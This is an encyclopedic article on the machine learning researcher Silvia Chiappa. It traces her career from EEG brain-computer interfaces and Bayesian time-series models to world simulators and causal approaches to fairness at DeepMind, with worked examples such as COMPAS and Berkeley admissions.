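# Silvia Chiappa: career and research from probabilistic time-series models to causal machine learning at DeepMind

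## Training, research posts and professional service

Silvia Chiappa is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, in London. On her homepage in December 2025, she described herself as a research scientist leading the Causal Intelligence team and an Honorary Professor in the Computer Science Department of University College London (UCL). No later change to these posts has been found. She places her work "at the intersection between statistical causality and machine learning". Statistical causality is the study of what data can reveal about causes, and machine learning is the study of programs that improve by learning from data.

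Chiappa began working on causality fairly late in her career. Until about 2017 she mostly modelled signals that change over time, beginning with recordings of brain activity for devices controlled by thought. By 2019 she was using causal methods to study when automated decisions are unfair, and she has since applied them to AI safety, language models and the choice of experiments.

### Probabilistic models and causal graphs

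A probabilistic model describes how data arise and gives a probability to every possible outcome. Many such models include a latent variable, a quantity that the model assumes but nobody observes, so researchers have to infer it from the data. Lung age is an example. Clinics can't measure it directly, but they can measure how many litres of air a patient blows out in one second and in total. In *A probabilistic model of biological ageing of the lungs*, Chiappa, Winn and colleagues (2013) defined the biological age of a group's lungs as the age at which healthy people have the same average lung function. In their data, 60-year-old smokers had a lung age of 68.

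Their model has two steps:

ã = u·a + v + ε

log(breath) = b₁ + b₂·ã + b₃·ã² + b₄·log(height) + η

The first line turns calendar age, a, into biological age, ã. The numbers u and v depend on whether the person smokes, has asthma or has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes eight groups. If u is above 1, the lungs age more than one year per calendar year. The second line turns biological age and height into the breath measurements. The term ε stands for everything else that affects the lungs, including genes and surroundings, and η stands for measurement noise.

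The latent variable is most useful for groups with little data. The team had 4,403 measurements from women in a British register of twins, of which 3,742 came from healthy women and 17 from smokers with asthma but no COPD. Seventeen measurements are too few to fit a separate ageing curve, but all eight groups share the b's, which the team estimated from the healthy women alone. The team therefore needed the 17 measurements only to estimate how far along the common curve that group was. The calculation also gives the uncertainty of this estimate. The results suggested that smoking together with lung disease ages the lungs more than either does alone, but the women reported their own asthma and COPD in questionnaires, and the model ignores how severe the disease was.

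A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. With probabilities attached, it is a causal Bayesian network. In the lung example, one arrow runs from smoking to biological age and another from biological age to breath. Chiappa and colleagues drew a similar diagram to describe how the measurements arise, but they did not use it to reason about interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. If people with asthma tend not to take up smoking, the graph needs an arrow from asthma to smoking as well as the one from asthma to biological age. Asthma will then be more common among non-smokers, and comparing them directly with smokers will make smoking look less harmful than it is. If an experimenter could assign smoking at random, asthma would no longer influence who smokes, the arrow between them would disappear,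 and the remaining difference between the groups would be the effect of smoking. Much of Chiappa's later research concerns what one can learn about such effects when the experiment is costly, unethical or impossible.

### From Bologna to DeepMind

In an undated interview with RE-WORK, a company that organises AI conferences, Chiappa traced her interest in mathematics to trigonometry puzzles she encountered at 12. She then attended a humanistic high school, the most prestigious in her home town, where a mathematics teacher trained her for the selection rounds of the Italian Mathematical Olympiad. She went on to earn a Diploma di Laurea in mathematics at the University of Bologna.

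Chiappa received her doctorate from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) but did the research at IDIAP, a research institute in Martigny, Switzerland. Her thesis, *Analysis and Classification of EEG Signals using Probabilistic Models* (Chiappa, 2006), applied latent-variable models to electrical recordings from the scalp. In practice David Barber was her main supervisor, although the title page lists José del R. Millán as thesis director, Samy Bengio as co-director and Barber as one of three examiners. In the acknowledgments she first thanks Barber for supervising her during the PhD, then Bengio for supervising her first two years at the institute, and Millán for introducing her to brain-computer interfaces. Her publications fit this account, with a 2004 paper with Bengio followed by several with Barber from 2005. Both men led the institute's machine learning group, Bengio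 for eight years and Barber during a three-year stay, according to Idiap's *Former Researchers*.

Chiappa then held three research posts, which her biographies list in different orders. Her homepage lists Bernhard Schölkopf's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, then Christopher Bishop's Machine Intelligence and Perception Group at Microsoft Research Cambridge, then the Statistical Laboratory of the University of Cambridge, where she worked with the statistician Philip Dawid. The introduction to the RE-WORK interview lists Microsoft first, then the Statistical Laboratory, then Max Planck.

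In an older biography on the lecture site VideoLectures, Chiappa wrote that she had been a postdoctoral fellow in Schölkopf's group and had moved to the Statistical Laboratory in September 2009. She did not mention Microsoft, her printed affiliation on the lung paper of May 2013. The order was therefore Max Planck, Statistical Laboratory, Microsoft, and RE-WORK's list is in reverse chronological order. The homepage order could be chronological only if she had later returned to the Statistical Laboratory, and there is no other evidence that she did.

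Chiappa held one post at Max Planck, in Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department, but sources name two institutes because the department changed institutes after she left. *Using Bayesian Dynamical Systems for Motion Template Libraries*, a 2008 conference paper on robot movement by Chiappa, Kober and Peters, gives their address as the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. The department now belongs to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Its website lists the paper as its own, with "Biologische Kybernetik" still attached to the entry. The Max Planck Society's catalogue assigns Jan Peters to Empirical Inference at Intelligent Systems in its entry for a follow-up paper, Chiappa and Peters's *Movement extraction by detecting dynamics switches and repetitions* (2011).

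Schölkopf and Dawid were both writing about causality by then. Chiappa's publications from those years were on other subjects, and we can only guess how much either of them influenced her later turn to causality.

Several dates are undocumented: her graduation from Bologna, her arrival in Tübingen, her departure from the Statistical Laboratory, the start and end of her Microsoft post, her appointment at UCL, and her start at DeepMind. She most likely moved to DeepMind between May 2013, when the lung paper lists her at Microsoft, and 2017, the date of her first paper with DeepMind colleagues. She is a Senior Research Scientist in the interview and a Staff Research Scientist in a biography on femtech.health, both undated. Her homepage gives her title as just "Research Scientist", followed by her leadership of the team.

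### Collaborators

Her co-authors change with each move, although a few stayed with her from one post to the next.

| Post | Firmest dates | Main co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| IDIAP and EPFL | Doctorate 2006 | José del R. Millán, Samy Bengio, David Barber |
| Max Planck Institute, Tübingen | Paper of 2008; left in 2009 | Jan Peters, Jens Kober, Koji Tsuda |
| Statistical Laboratory, Cambridge | From September 2009 | David Barber, Ali Taylan Cemgil, Jan Peters |
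| Microsoft Research Cambridge | Paper of May 2013 | John Winn, Tim Spector |
| DeepMind | Papers from 2017 | Ulrich Paquet, William Isaac, Ray Jiang, Aldo Pacchiano, Alan Malek, Virginia Aglietti |

Barber collaborated with Chiappa for longer than the others did. They edited the book *Bayesian Time Series Models* with Cemgil in 2011 and were still writing together in 2015, nine years after her thesis. He also went on to become a professor at UCL, where she is now an honorary professor.

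At DeepMind, Chiappa's co-authors differ by subject. She worked with Shakir Mohamed, Daan Wierstra and Sébastien Racanière on simulated environments, and with Paquet on finding the laws of motion in video. She wrote papers on fairness with Isaac, Jiang and Pacchiano, and a survey of the field with Luca Oneto. Malek and Aglietti are her most frequent co-authors on causal experiments, in several cases together with Limor Gultchin or Alexis Bellot. She has also written with Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey, who study the incentives of AI systems, about how predictions can be unfair even when the training labels are fair.

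### Service and teaching

Chiappa's most visible professional service is editing the proceedings of AISTATS 2020, the 23rd International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, published as PMLR's *Volume 108* (2020). Her co-editor was Roberto Calandra, a researcher in robotics and machine learning. AISTATS has brought together researchers from artificial intelligence, machine learning and statistics since 1985. Its proceedings are usually edited by the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, but the conference's home page, AISTATS's *The 23rd International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics*, does not list the chairs, so it is unconfirmed whether Chiappa or Calandra held that post.

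AISTATS 2020 was planned for Palermo, Sicily, but was held online from 26 to 28 August, in the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic. The dblp record, *23rd AISTATS 2020*, lists the location as "Online", with Palermo in brackets. PMLR (2020) dates the proceedings to 3 June, almost three months before the conference.

She has taught mostly in short courses. In 2010 she lectured on graphical models, which include causal graphs, at a summer school in Sardinia on cognitive science and machine learning. Her website lists her invited talks, lectures and tutorials since 2019, with the latest entry from 2023. In 2019 she contributed to the applied machine learning module of UCL's master's degree, gave tutorials or lectures on fairness in Sestri Levante and at the Technical University of Denmark, and took part in a tutorial on safe machine learning at ICML, one of the field's largest conferences.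 From 2020 more of the titles concern causality, including a course on causal representation learning at ETH Zurich that year and lectures on causal learning in Corfu in 2022. She also taught at summer schools in Oxford and Cambridge, and at an autumn school in Bayesian statistics in Marseille in 2023.

Her invited talks show the same shift. In 2021 she spoke at a workshop on fairness "through the Lens of Causality and Robustness" at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. In 2022 she spoke at a workshop on causal inference at the Simons Institute in Berkeley and at the annual meeting of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in London. The London talk is notable because few researchers at industrial AI laboratories regularly speak to mathematical statisticians.

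### Views on the field

Chiappa has said little in public about AI outside her papers and lectures. The main exception is the RE-WORK interview, in which she was asked which technologies excited her and named the progress machine learning could bring to medicine. She had already worked on medical applications, first on brain-computer interfaces for people with physical impairments and then on the lung study.

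She advised newcomers to learn the mathematics first: linear algebra, probabilistic reasoning, statistics and optimization. She thought that someone who studied deep learning, the training of large neural networks, without that background would get "a very myopic view about it". She had followed the same order herself, completing a mathematics degree and spending years on probabilistic modelling before she worked on neural networks at DeepMind. She also recommended doing many varied practical projects to develop a feeling for how algorithms behave and, as a shortcut, reading blog posts in which leading researchers distil their areas.

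Chiappa identified workplace policies and culture as a barrier that keeps women out of the industry or makes them leave it. She argued that they do too little to support a balance between work and family, which makes it extremely difficult for women with a family to look after, especially if they want to reach senior positions. She proposed on-site childcare, flexible or part-time hours, and career paths that take family commitments into account. She also wanted employers to give up the idea that the ideal worker is "committed to their work above all else". In 2020 she was an invited speaker at a University of Bristol event on opportunities for women and non-binary people in mathematics.

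## Models of hidden dynamics, from brain signals to simulated environments

From her first papers on brain-computer interfaces in 2001 to a paper on video in 2019, Chiappa mostly worked on inferring a hidden process from a noisy sequence of measurements. The hidden process was at first activity in the brain, later the type of movement a person was making, and then the state of a video game. The 2013 lung study used the same approach for a quantity that was not part of a sequence.

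### Classifying brain signals

A brain-computer interface lets a person control a device, such as a cursor or a wheelchair, through brain activity. Chiappa's thesis used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The equipment is cheap and portable, and it registers changes within milliseconds. But each electrode picks up signals from many neurons at once, and blinks, swallowing and mains electricity easily mask the brain's signal.

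Her volunteers imagined moving their left hand, imagined moving their right hand, or thought of words beginning with a chosen letter. A program had to tell from the EEG which of the three tasks a person was performing. The volunteers switched tasks without resting, and the program had no information about when each imagined movement began. This makes an interface more flexible for the user but makes the signal harder to classify.

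In the first experiment, two healthy people with no experience of such systems had their EEG recorded on three consecutive days. Chiappa measured signal strength between 8 and 30 Hz, because some rhythms in this range weaken when a person moves a hand or imagines moving it. Each example covered two seconds of EEG, divided into seven overlapping half-second windows. She trained the classifiers on the first two days and tested them on the last session of the third day, with almost 1,000 examples per person.

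She compared generative and discriminative classifiers. A generative classifier has a separate probabilistic model of the signal for each task and chooses the task whose model gives a new signal the highest probability. A discriminative classifier directly learns the probability of each task given the signal. She tested both kinds with and without information about the order of the seven windows.

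| Classifier | Kind | Uses order | Error, person A | Error, person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output hidden Markov model | Discriminative | Yes | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron, a small neural network | Discriminative | No | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Hidden Markov model | Generative | Yes | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | Generative | No | 24.1% | 27.5% |

The best classifier was right about 81% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Chiappa attributed the weaker generative results to training each model on examples of only one task, so that training never concentrates on the differences between tasks. The order of the windows made almost no difference to the generative classifiers. In *HMM and IOHMM Modeling of EEG Rhythms for Asynchronous BCI Systems* (2004), Chiappa and Bengio had already concluded that neither hidden Markov model used temporal information adequately,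 probably because its design included too little prior knowledge.

The winning model also depended on Chiappa's new training method, which labels every window and raises the probability of the correct label throughout the sequence relative to that of the other tasks' labels. When she trained the model with an existing method that uses one label at the end of each sequence, its errors were 34.8% and 36.8%.

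She then built into the generative classifier the assumption that each EEG electrode records a weighted sum of independent sources in the brain and outside it. On a public dataset of real finger presses, the new model had an error of 16.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, which was about as good as the winning entry in a 2003 competition. On the three mental tasks, now with one-second segments, it performed about as well overall as support vector machines, a standard kind of discriminative classifier. The new model's errors ranged from 24% to 34% for the best of three volunteers and from 43% to 53% for the worst.

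Performance could fall sharply when the training and test data came from different days. For one volunteer, the error on the first day's recordings was 31.4% after training on data from the same day and 45.6% after training on data from the second day. Many published results came from training and testing on the same day, and Chiappa argued that they were too optimistic for a device that people would use day after day.

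One possible reason is that people change how they perform a task. When Chiappa allowed each task to have three signal patterns, two volunteers mostly kept to one pattern in the first session and switched rapidly between patterns in later ones. Allowing for several patterns lowered these two volunteers' error rates by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points, but it did not help the third overall. Letting each source depend on its own recent past brought no improvement. She suspected that EEG dynamics change too much for a single linear model.

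### The state-space model and its Bayesian version

In the second half of the thesis, Chiappa turned from classifying EEG to separating it into its components. She used a state-space model, in which a hidden state evolves over time and produces each observation. The linear Gaussian version has two equations:

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + noise

v_t = B·h_t + noise

Here h_t is the hidden state at time t and v_t is the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and B describes how the state appears in the measurements. Both noise terms follow a normal distribution.

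Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.5 and B is 1. After the previous measurement, the estimate of the state was 10, with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 4. The next state should be about 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the noise in the first equation has a variance of 2, the variance of this prediction is 0.5² × 4 + 2 = 3. A measurement of 9 then arrives, with a noise variance of 1. The measurement is more reliable than the prediction, so the estimate moves most of the way towards it, closing 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of the gap. The new estimate is 5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8, and its variance falls to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Repeating this step along the sequence is called Kalman filtering. A second pass, Kalman smoothing, runs backwards and uses later measurements to improve earlier estimates.

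For EEG, Chiappa built A from rotations. A 10 Hz rhythm sampled 500 times a second, for example, corresponds to a state that turns 7.2 degrees at each step. This let her look for components at chosen frequencies in the raw signal, without first filtering out the rest. It also allowed more components than electrodes, unlike standard source-separation methods. But she had to fix the frequencies and the number of components in advance, and nobody knows the right number for EEG.

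A Bayesian treatment removes much of this difficulty by giving A and B probability distributions. The researcher can start with more components than needed and a preference for small weights in B, and the weights of the unnecessary components shrink towards zero. The exact calculation is intractable, so variational Bayes approximates it by treating the parameters and the hidden states as independent and updating each in turn while holding the other fixed.

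Barber and Chiappa (2006), in *Unified Inference for Variational Bayesian Linear Gaussian State-Space Models*, found a way to carry out the update of the hidden states with standard Kalman routines. Earlier variational methods had needed their own algorithms, because uncertainty about the parameters adds a term to the equations. The one-dimensional case, with a noise variance of 1, shows the idea. If B is an uncertain number b with mean b̄ and variance s, the average squared error is

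average of (v − b·h)² = (v − b̄·h)² + s·h²

An ordinary Kalman filter does not account for the last term, s·h². But this term equals (0 − √s·h)², the squared error of a second, imaginary measurement that came out as 0. Adding this measurement to the data turns the problem back into an ordinary state-space model. The same method works for the uncertainty in A. Researchers can therefore use Kalman routines that engineers have refined for decades, including versions that remain numerically stable on very long sequences.

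In an artificial test in her thesis, Chiappa mixed three components into three very noisy signals and started the model with five. The model removed two and estimated the other three reasonably well. She then applied it to three seconds of raw EEG from four electrodes, recorded while a person imagined moving the right hand. Of 16 initial components, the model removed four, all at the frequencies related to movement. She had set four components to 50 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity, and two of them moved to other frequencies present in the signal. A nonlinear method spread the movement-related activity over five components, mixed with other frequencies. The artificial test is stronger evidence because the true components of real EEG are unknown. Chiappa considered the model too slow, as it stood, for classifying EEG.

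Barber, Cemgil and Chiappa also wrote the opening chapter of *Bayesian Time Series Models*, which covers inference and estimation. In 2015, Barber and Chiappa published a chapter on latent Markov models in a book on neural and clinical data.

### Dividing movements into segments

The Bayesian state-space model can also sort recordings into groups. Chiappa and Barber (2007) described two methods, one for sequences whose dynamics are similar overall and one for sequences that are similar at the same moments. Both methods determine the number of groups largely automatically.

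With Jens Kober and Jan Peters, Chiappa used this kind of grouping to teach robots movements from human examples. They tested it on ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. They grouped recorded movements of human players by their dynamics and obtained a model of each type of movement. Such a model can generate movements as well as recognise them, so they could use it to play the game with a simulated SARCOS arm, a robot arm built like a human one.

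This works when each recording contains one movement. A long recording usually contains many, and the boundaries are unknown. A switching model handles this with several sets of parameters, called regimes, and a hidden variable that indicates which regime is active at each step. Inferring the most probable regime at each step divides the sequence into segments. Chiappa had suggested such an extension at the end of her thesis, and in 2008 she published a Bayesian version that finds segments without labelled examples.

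An ordinary switching model is a Markov model: the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one. This makes it bad at representing how long segments last. If π is the probability of staying in the same regime for another step, the probability that a segment lasts exactly d steps is

p(d) = π^(d−1)·(1 − π)

As Chiappa (2014) explains in *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models*, this is a geometric distribution, so the most likely segment length is always a single step. With π = 0.9, segments last ten steps on average, but a length of one has a probability of 10%, while a length of ten has a probability of only 3.9%. Real movements don't follow this pattern, since a jump, for example, takes roughly the same time on each occasion and always longer than a hundredth of a second.

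One remedy is to replace each regime with several identical copies that the model must pass through in order. With five copies, no segment can be shorter than five steps, and the most likely length can be well above that. Explicit-duration models are more flexible because the researcher can choose any distribution for segment lengths. When a segment begins, the model draws its length from that distribution, and a counter tracks the steps remaining. When the counter runs out, the model draws a new regime and a new length.

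The idea came from speech research in 1980, and researchers in several fields had since developed their own versions. Chiappa showed that these versions differ in what the extra variables record: the time left in the segment, the time since it began, or both. A model that records when a segment began can treat it as independent of everything before it, while recording both ends lets the observations within the segment depend on one another in any way.

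Counters also make it possible to find repetitions. Someone who hops twice on the left foot stays in the same regime, so an ordinary switching model produces one long segment. An explicit-duration model can separate the two hops because it can start a new segment and reset the hidden state to its starting point without changing regime. Chiappa and Peters had used counters this way in their 2010 paper on movement extraction. The monograph's examples include the leg positions of a person who jumps and hops, and the noisy positions of a two-wheeled robot that alternates between straight movements and turns.

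### Simulated environments

At DeepMind, Chiappa replaced the matrices with neural networks and added actions. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017), Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames of a video game from earlier frames and the player's actions. An agent can use such a simulator to test actions without taking them in the actual environment. Researchers now call these systems world models, and newer ones are far more capable. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, could generate a scene from a text description and let a user move around in it for a few minutes.

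The 2017 simulator has the same two parts as a state-space model:

s_t = f(s_(t−1), a_(t−1), x_(t−1))

x̂_t = D(s_t)

The network f computes the hidden state s from the previous state, action a and frame x. The network D then turns the hidden state into a predicted frame x̂. In the leading earlier simulator, by Oh and colleagues in 2015, actions affected the predicted frame but did not directly affect the hidden state.

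Once the simulator runs out of real frames, it has to take its own predictions as input, and errors can build up. Earlier researchers had trained such networks at least partly on real frames because they believed this helped the network correct its mistakes. Chiappa and colleagues compared different mixtures of real and predicted frames on ten Atari games. They recorded a trained agent playing and used five million frames for training and one million for testing. The simulator received ten real frames and then, in the main comparison, predicted the next 15.

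Training the simulator only on its own predictions gave the lowest error 100 steps ahead. In Seaquest, an underwater game, a simulator trained only on real frames soon lost the existing fish and never produced new ones. One trained on its own predictions learned to add new fish, usually in the right places, but drew them less sharply. The team concluded that this kind of training shifts the network's capacity from the details of each frame to the dynamics of the game. In Breakout, however, the simulator trained this way lost the ball, and a mixture of real and predicted frames worked better there and in three other games. The lost ball did not show up in the measured error because it affects only a few pixels.

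The team also tested the simulator on a car-racing game and on randomly generated 3D mazes. It predicted the race accurately for up to several hundred steps and the mazes reasonably well after 200. When a person exploring a simulated maze turned full circle, the same walls came back into view, although the ends of long corridors were less consistent. People also played simulated Pong for 500 frames and Breakout for 350, with correct scoring. In these tests, simulators trained partly on real frames lasted longer than those trained only on predictions, which suggests that training only on predictions had fitted the simulators too closely to the recorded agent's style of play.

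Another version updated the hidden state without producing a picture at every step, which saved about 200 million arithmetic operations per step on Atari. Its long-term predictions were usually worse, though better on some difficult games. In the mazes, the team used a simulator to steer an agent towards views unlike those it had just seen. The agent moved through corridors faster than one acting at random, but its memory held only ten frames, so it could go down the same corridor twice.

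The simulator was deterministic, so it could not represent an environment where the same action can have different results. It also had trouble tracking the separate ghosts in Ms Pacman, because nothing in its hidden state corresponded to an individual object. *Unsupervised Separation of Dynamics from Pixels* (Chiappa and Paquet, 2019) addressed this second problem with a method that learns to track each object separately from unlabelled images. The method describes the motion with linear equations like those in Chiappa's thesis, which makes exact inference possible again, and people can use the same trained model to answer different questions without retraining it.

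Chiappa and colleagues also found that if a certain sequence of actions had always accompanied an event in the training data, the simulator could predict the event from those actions rather than from its actual cause. More recordings of the same agent would not correct this, because the actions and the event would keep occurring together. Someone would have to take the actions in other circumstances and see whether the event still followed.

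## Fairness as a question about causal paths

Records of past decisions about people, like recordings of game play, show what occurred together but not why. If a college admitted fewer women than men, the figures alone are not enough to tell whether it discriminated. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, used the causal graph to address this question. They call a dataset unfair if the graph behind it contains an unfair causal path, a chain of arrows from a sensitive attribute to the outcome or to another variable in the data. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not unfairly depend.

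*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses graduate admissions at Berkeley as its main example. According to the paper, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women in a dataset of 4,526 applicants. The whole difference ran through department choice, because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates.

A graph of such a process has a direct arrow from gender to admission and an indirect route through department. The direct arrow means that the college treats equally qualified applicants to the same department differently by gender, which is unfair. The indirect route is harder to judge, and Chiappa and Isaac distinguished three cases in *Causal Bayesian Networks* (2019), a post on DeepMind's website. If women choose their departments freely, the route is fair. If historical or cultural pressure steers them, the arrow from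 gender to department is unfair. If the college lowers admission rates in departments because women prefer them, the arrow from department to admission is partly unfair. The admission figures could be the same in all three cases.

Some differences between groups involve no unfair path. If education influences both people's religious beliefs and their chances of being hired, hiring rates will differ between religions even when the employer looks only at education.

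### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness measure

Chiappa and Isaac applied this view to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 52% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high risk score | 58% | 33% |
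| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Had a low score, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica pointed to the last two rows: the tool's errors hurt black defendants more often. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate. Other researchers confirmed this, and also showed that an imperfect tool cannot have both equal error rates and calibration if the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be a group's reoffending rate, t the share of reoffenders with a high score and f the share of non-reoffenders with a high score. Then

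share of high scorers who reoffend = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

If the tool gave high scores to 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups, its error rates would be equal. But with reoffending rates of 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, 72% of black high scorers and 60% of white high scorers would reoffend, so the tool would not be calibrated.

Many people took this as an unavoidable trade-off, but Chiappa and Isaac argued that neither measure suits the case. Equal error rates and calibration both compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they don't test whether race influenced those outcomes unfairly. A system that perfectly reproduced a discriminating college's past decisions would pass both tests because it made no errors, yet it would continue to discriminate. These measures are appropriate only if every path from the sensitive attribute to the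 outcome is fair. Demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, is appropriate if every path is unfair. But a college would wrongly fail this test if its admission rates differed between groups only because their members freely chose different departments.

Recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data depends on policing. Police patrols concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, often with many poor and non-white residents, so arrests are a distorted measure of offending. Chiappa and Isaac therefore drew one path from race to recorded reoffending through neighbourhood, which the data do not include, and another through prior arrests. If these paths are unfair, the conflict between the two fairness measures is irrelevant. The argument gives good reason to be wary of the recorded outcomes, but it does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. Chiappa and Isaac called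 their graph a possible one, relied on earlier research for the claims about policing, and did not estimate how much each path contributes to the 13-point gap in reoffending.

They also showed why it can be a mistake to withhold the sensitive attribute from a model. For example, a music school's entrance test might mark women down while its final exam is fair. A model trained to predict exam results from entrance scores alone will underrate women. A model that is also given each student's gender can correct for the marking-down and recover the student's aptitude.

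### Correcting a decision along the unfair paths

When some causal paths are fair and others are not, Chiappa's approach removes only the unfair part of the influence. A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that acts along chosen paths. It is an average over a population, so judging a single decision requires a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened to the same individual if some variable had been different.

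In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. This treats every influence of the attribute as unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) changed the attribute only along the unfair paths. Berkeley's decision on a woman's application would be fair if it stayed the same when her sex was changed to male along the direct path to admission, with her choice of department left unchanged.

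An invented example shows the calculation. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let M and L be two measurements of an applicant, and let Y be the predicted score:

M = −2A + e_m

L = A + 0.5M + e_l

Y = −A + M + L

The noise terms e_m and e_l stand for everything else that affects an applicant's measurements. One woman has M = 1 and L = 3, so her uncorrected score is −1 + 1 + 3 = 3. The correction has four steps.

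1. Mark the unfair paths. Here they are the direct arrow from A to Y and every path through M. The path from A through L alone is fair.
2. Infer her noise terms from the equations: e_m = 1 + 2 = 3 and e_l = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.
3. Recompute the affected variables with A at its baseline of 0 along the unfair paths only. M becomes 0 + 3 = 3. L becomes 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 4, where the 1 stays because the arrow from A to L is fair.
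4. Predict from the corrected values, again with A = 0 on the direct arrow: Y = 0 + 3 + 4 = 7.

The path-specific effect gives the same answer. In a linear model, one calculates it by multiplying the coefficients along each unfair path and adding the products. These are −1 for the direct arrow, −2 × 1 = −2 through M, and −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1 through M and then L. The total is −4, and removing it raises the score from 3 to 7.

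Earlier methods discarded more information than Chiappa's, which keeps both e_m and e_l. Nabi and Shpitser trained a model while constraining the average unfair effect to be small, then averaged over M and L when making predictions. If their model meets the constraint by setting the arrows from A to M and from A to Y to zero, the averages are M = 0 and L = 1, and every woman gets a score of 1 whatever her measurements. A constraint proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues cancels M out of the prediction and gives this woman 2.5, which keeps e_l but loses e_m.

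Keeping e_m = 3 assumes that this applicant would have had the same noise term as a man. No experiment can check this, because nobody can observe the same person under both values of A. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explained the problem for counterfactual fairness in general. Suppose that a person's noise terms for M under A = 0 and A = 1 are normally distributed with equal spread and have a correlation of ρ. The best estimate of this woman's M under A = 0 is 3ρ, and her corrected score is 2.5 + 4.5ρ. That score is 7 if ρ is 1, 4.75 if ρ is 0.5, and 2.5 if ρ is 0, but ρ cannot be estimated from data. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, recommends more work on ranges of possible answers. The statistician Philip Dawid, with whom Chiappa had worked in Cambridge, had called such assumptions metaphysical about twenty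 years earlier, though he accepted that counterfactuals have some genuine uses.

### Nonlinear models and experiments

The linear calculation also goes wrong if the equations do not match the data. If the true effect of A on M is curved, the part the straight line misses ends up in the estimate of e_m. The supposedly personal noise term then contains information about sex, and the correction puts that information back into the prediction.

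Chiappa therefore gave each variable that needs correcting its own latent variable, H, and replaced the linear equations with neural networks. A second network estimates the distribution of H from a person's data. This design is a variational autoencoder, which uses the same kind of approximation as Chiappa's Bayesian work on EEG. During training, a penalty with weight β pushes the distributions of H for men and women towards each other. To make a prediction, the program draws 500 values of H. For each value, it recomputes the affected variables with A set to its baseline along the unfair paths. It then averages the results.

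The main test was to predict whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. Chiappa counted the direct effect of sex and all its effects through marital status as unfair, and kept its other effects through education, occupation and working hours.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 82.7% |
| Chiappa's correction, β = 0 | 81.2% |
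| Chiappa's correction, β = 5,000 | About 78% |
| Chiappa's correction, β = 10,000 | 73.4% |
| Averaging, with practically no fairness constraint | 73.8% |
| Averaging, with the unfair effect almost removed | 73.4% |

The last two rows show that averaging lost about nine points even when the model had no real fairness constraint, so the loss came from discarding information rather than removing unfairness. Chiappa and Gillam described an accuracy of about 74% on this dataset as that of a dummy classifier.

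The evidence that the correction produced fair predictions is weaker. Chiappa took 78% as the fair accuracy because the distributions of H looked similar for men and women at β = 5,000, but she did not measure how much of the unfair effect remained. Accuracy is also hard to interpret here because the recorded incomes include the influence the method is meant to remove.

On a second dataset, of 1,000 German loan applicants, accuracy was 76.0% with or without the correction at every value of β. The test set had only 300 people, so this shows little more than that the correction caused no obvious loss of accuracy.

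The 2018 preprint contains a more informative experiment, which the final paper leaves out. Chiappa and Gillam added direct discrimination against women to the Berkeley data, so they knew which influence the method had to remove. A model that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate. The corrected model reached 67.1%, close to the 67.9% target.

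### What the data cannot supply

All these results depend on a causal graph that someone has to provide. Chiappa named this requirement as a limitation and planned to relax it. For the Adult data, she took the graph from Nabi and Shpitser. The problem persists. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the case in which the graph is in doubt. Even with the right graph, deciding whether a path is fair requires a moral and social judgement that calculation can't replace. People who disagree about whether the path through marital status to income is fair will correct the same data differently.

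Some effects cannot be calculated even from a correct graph and unlimited data. For example, if an unobserved variable influences both M and Y, researchers cannot tell from the data how much of their association is causal. In *PC-Fairness* (2019), Wu, Wu and colleagues called this a critical barrier to using causal measures of fairness in practice.

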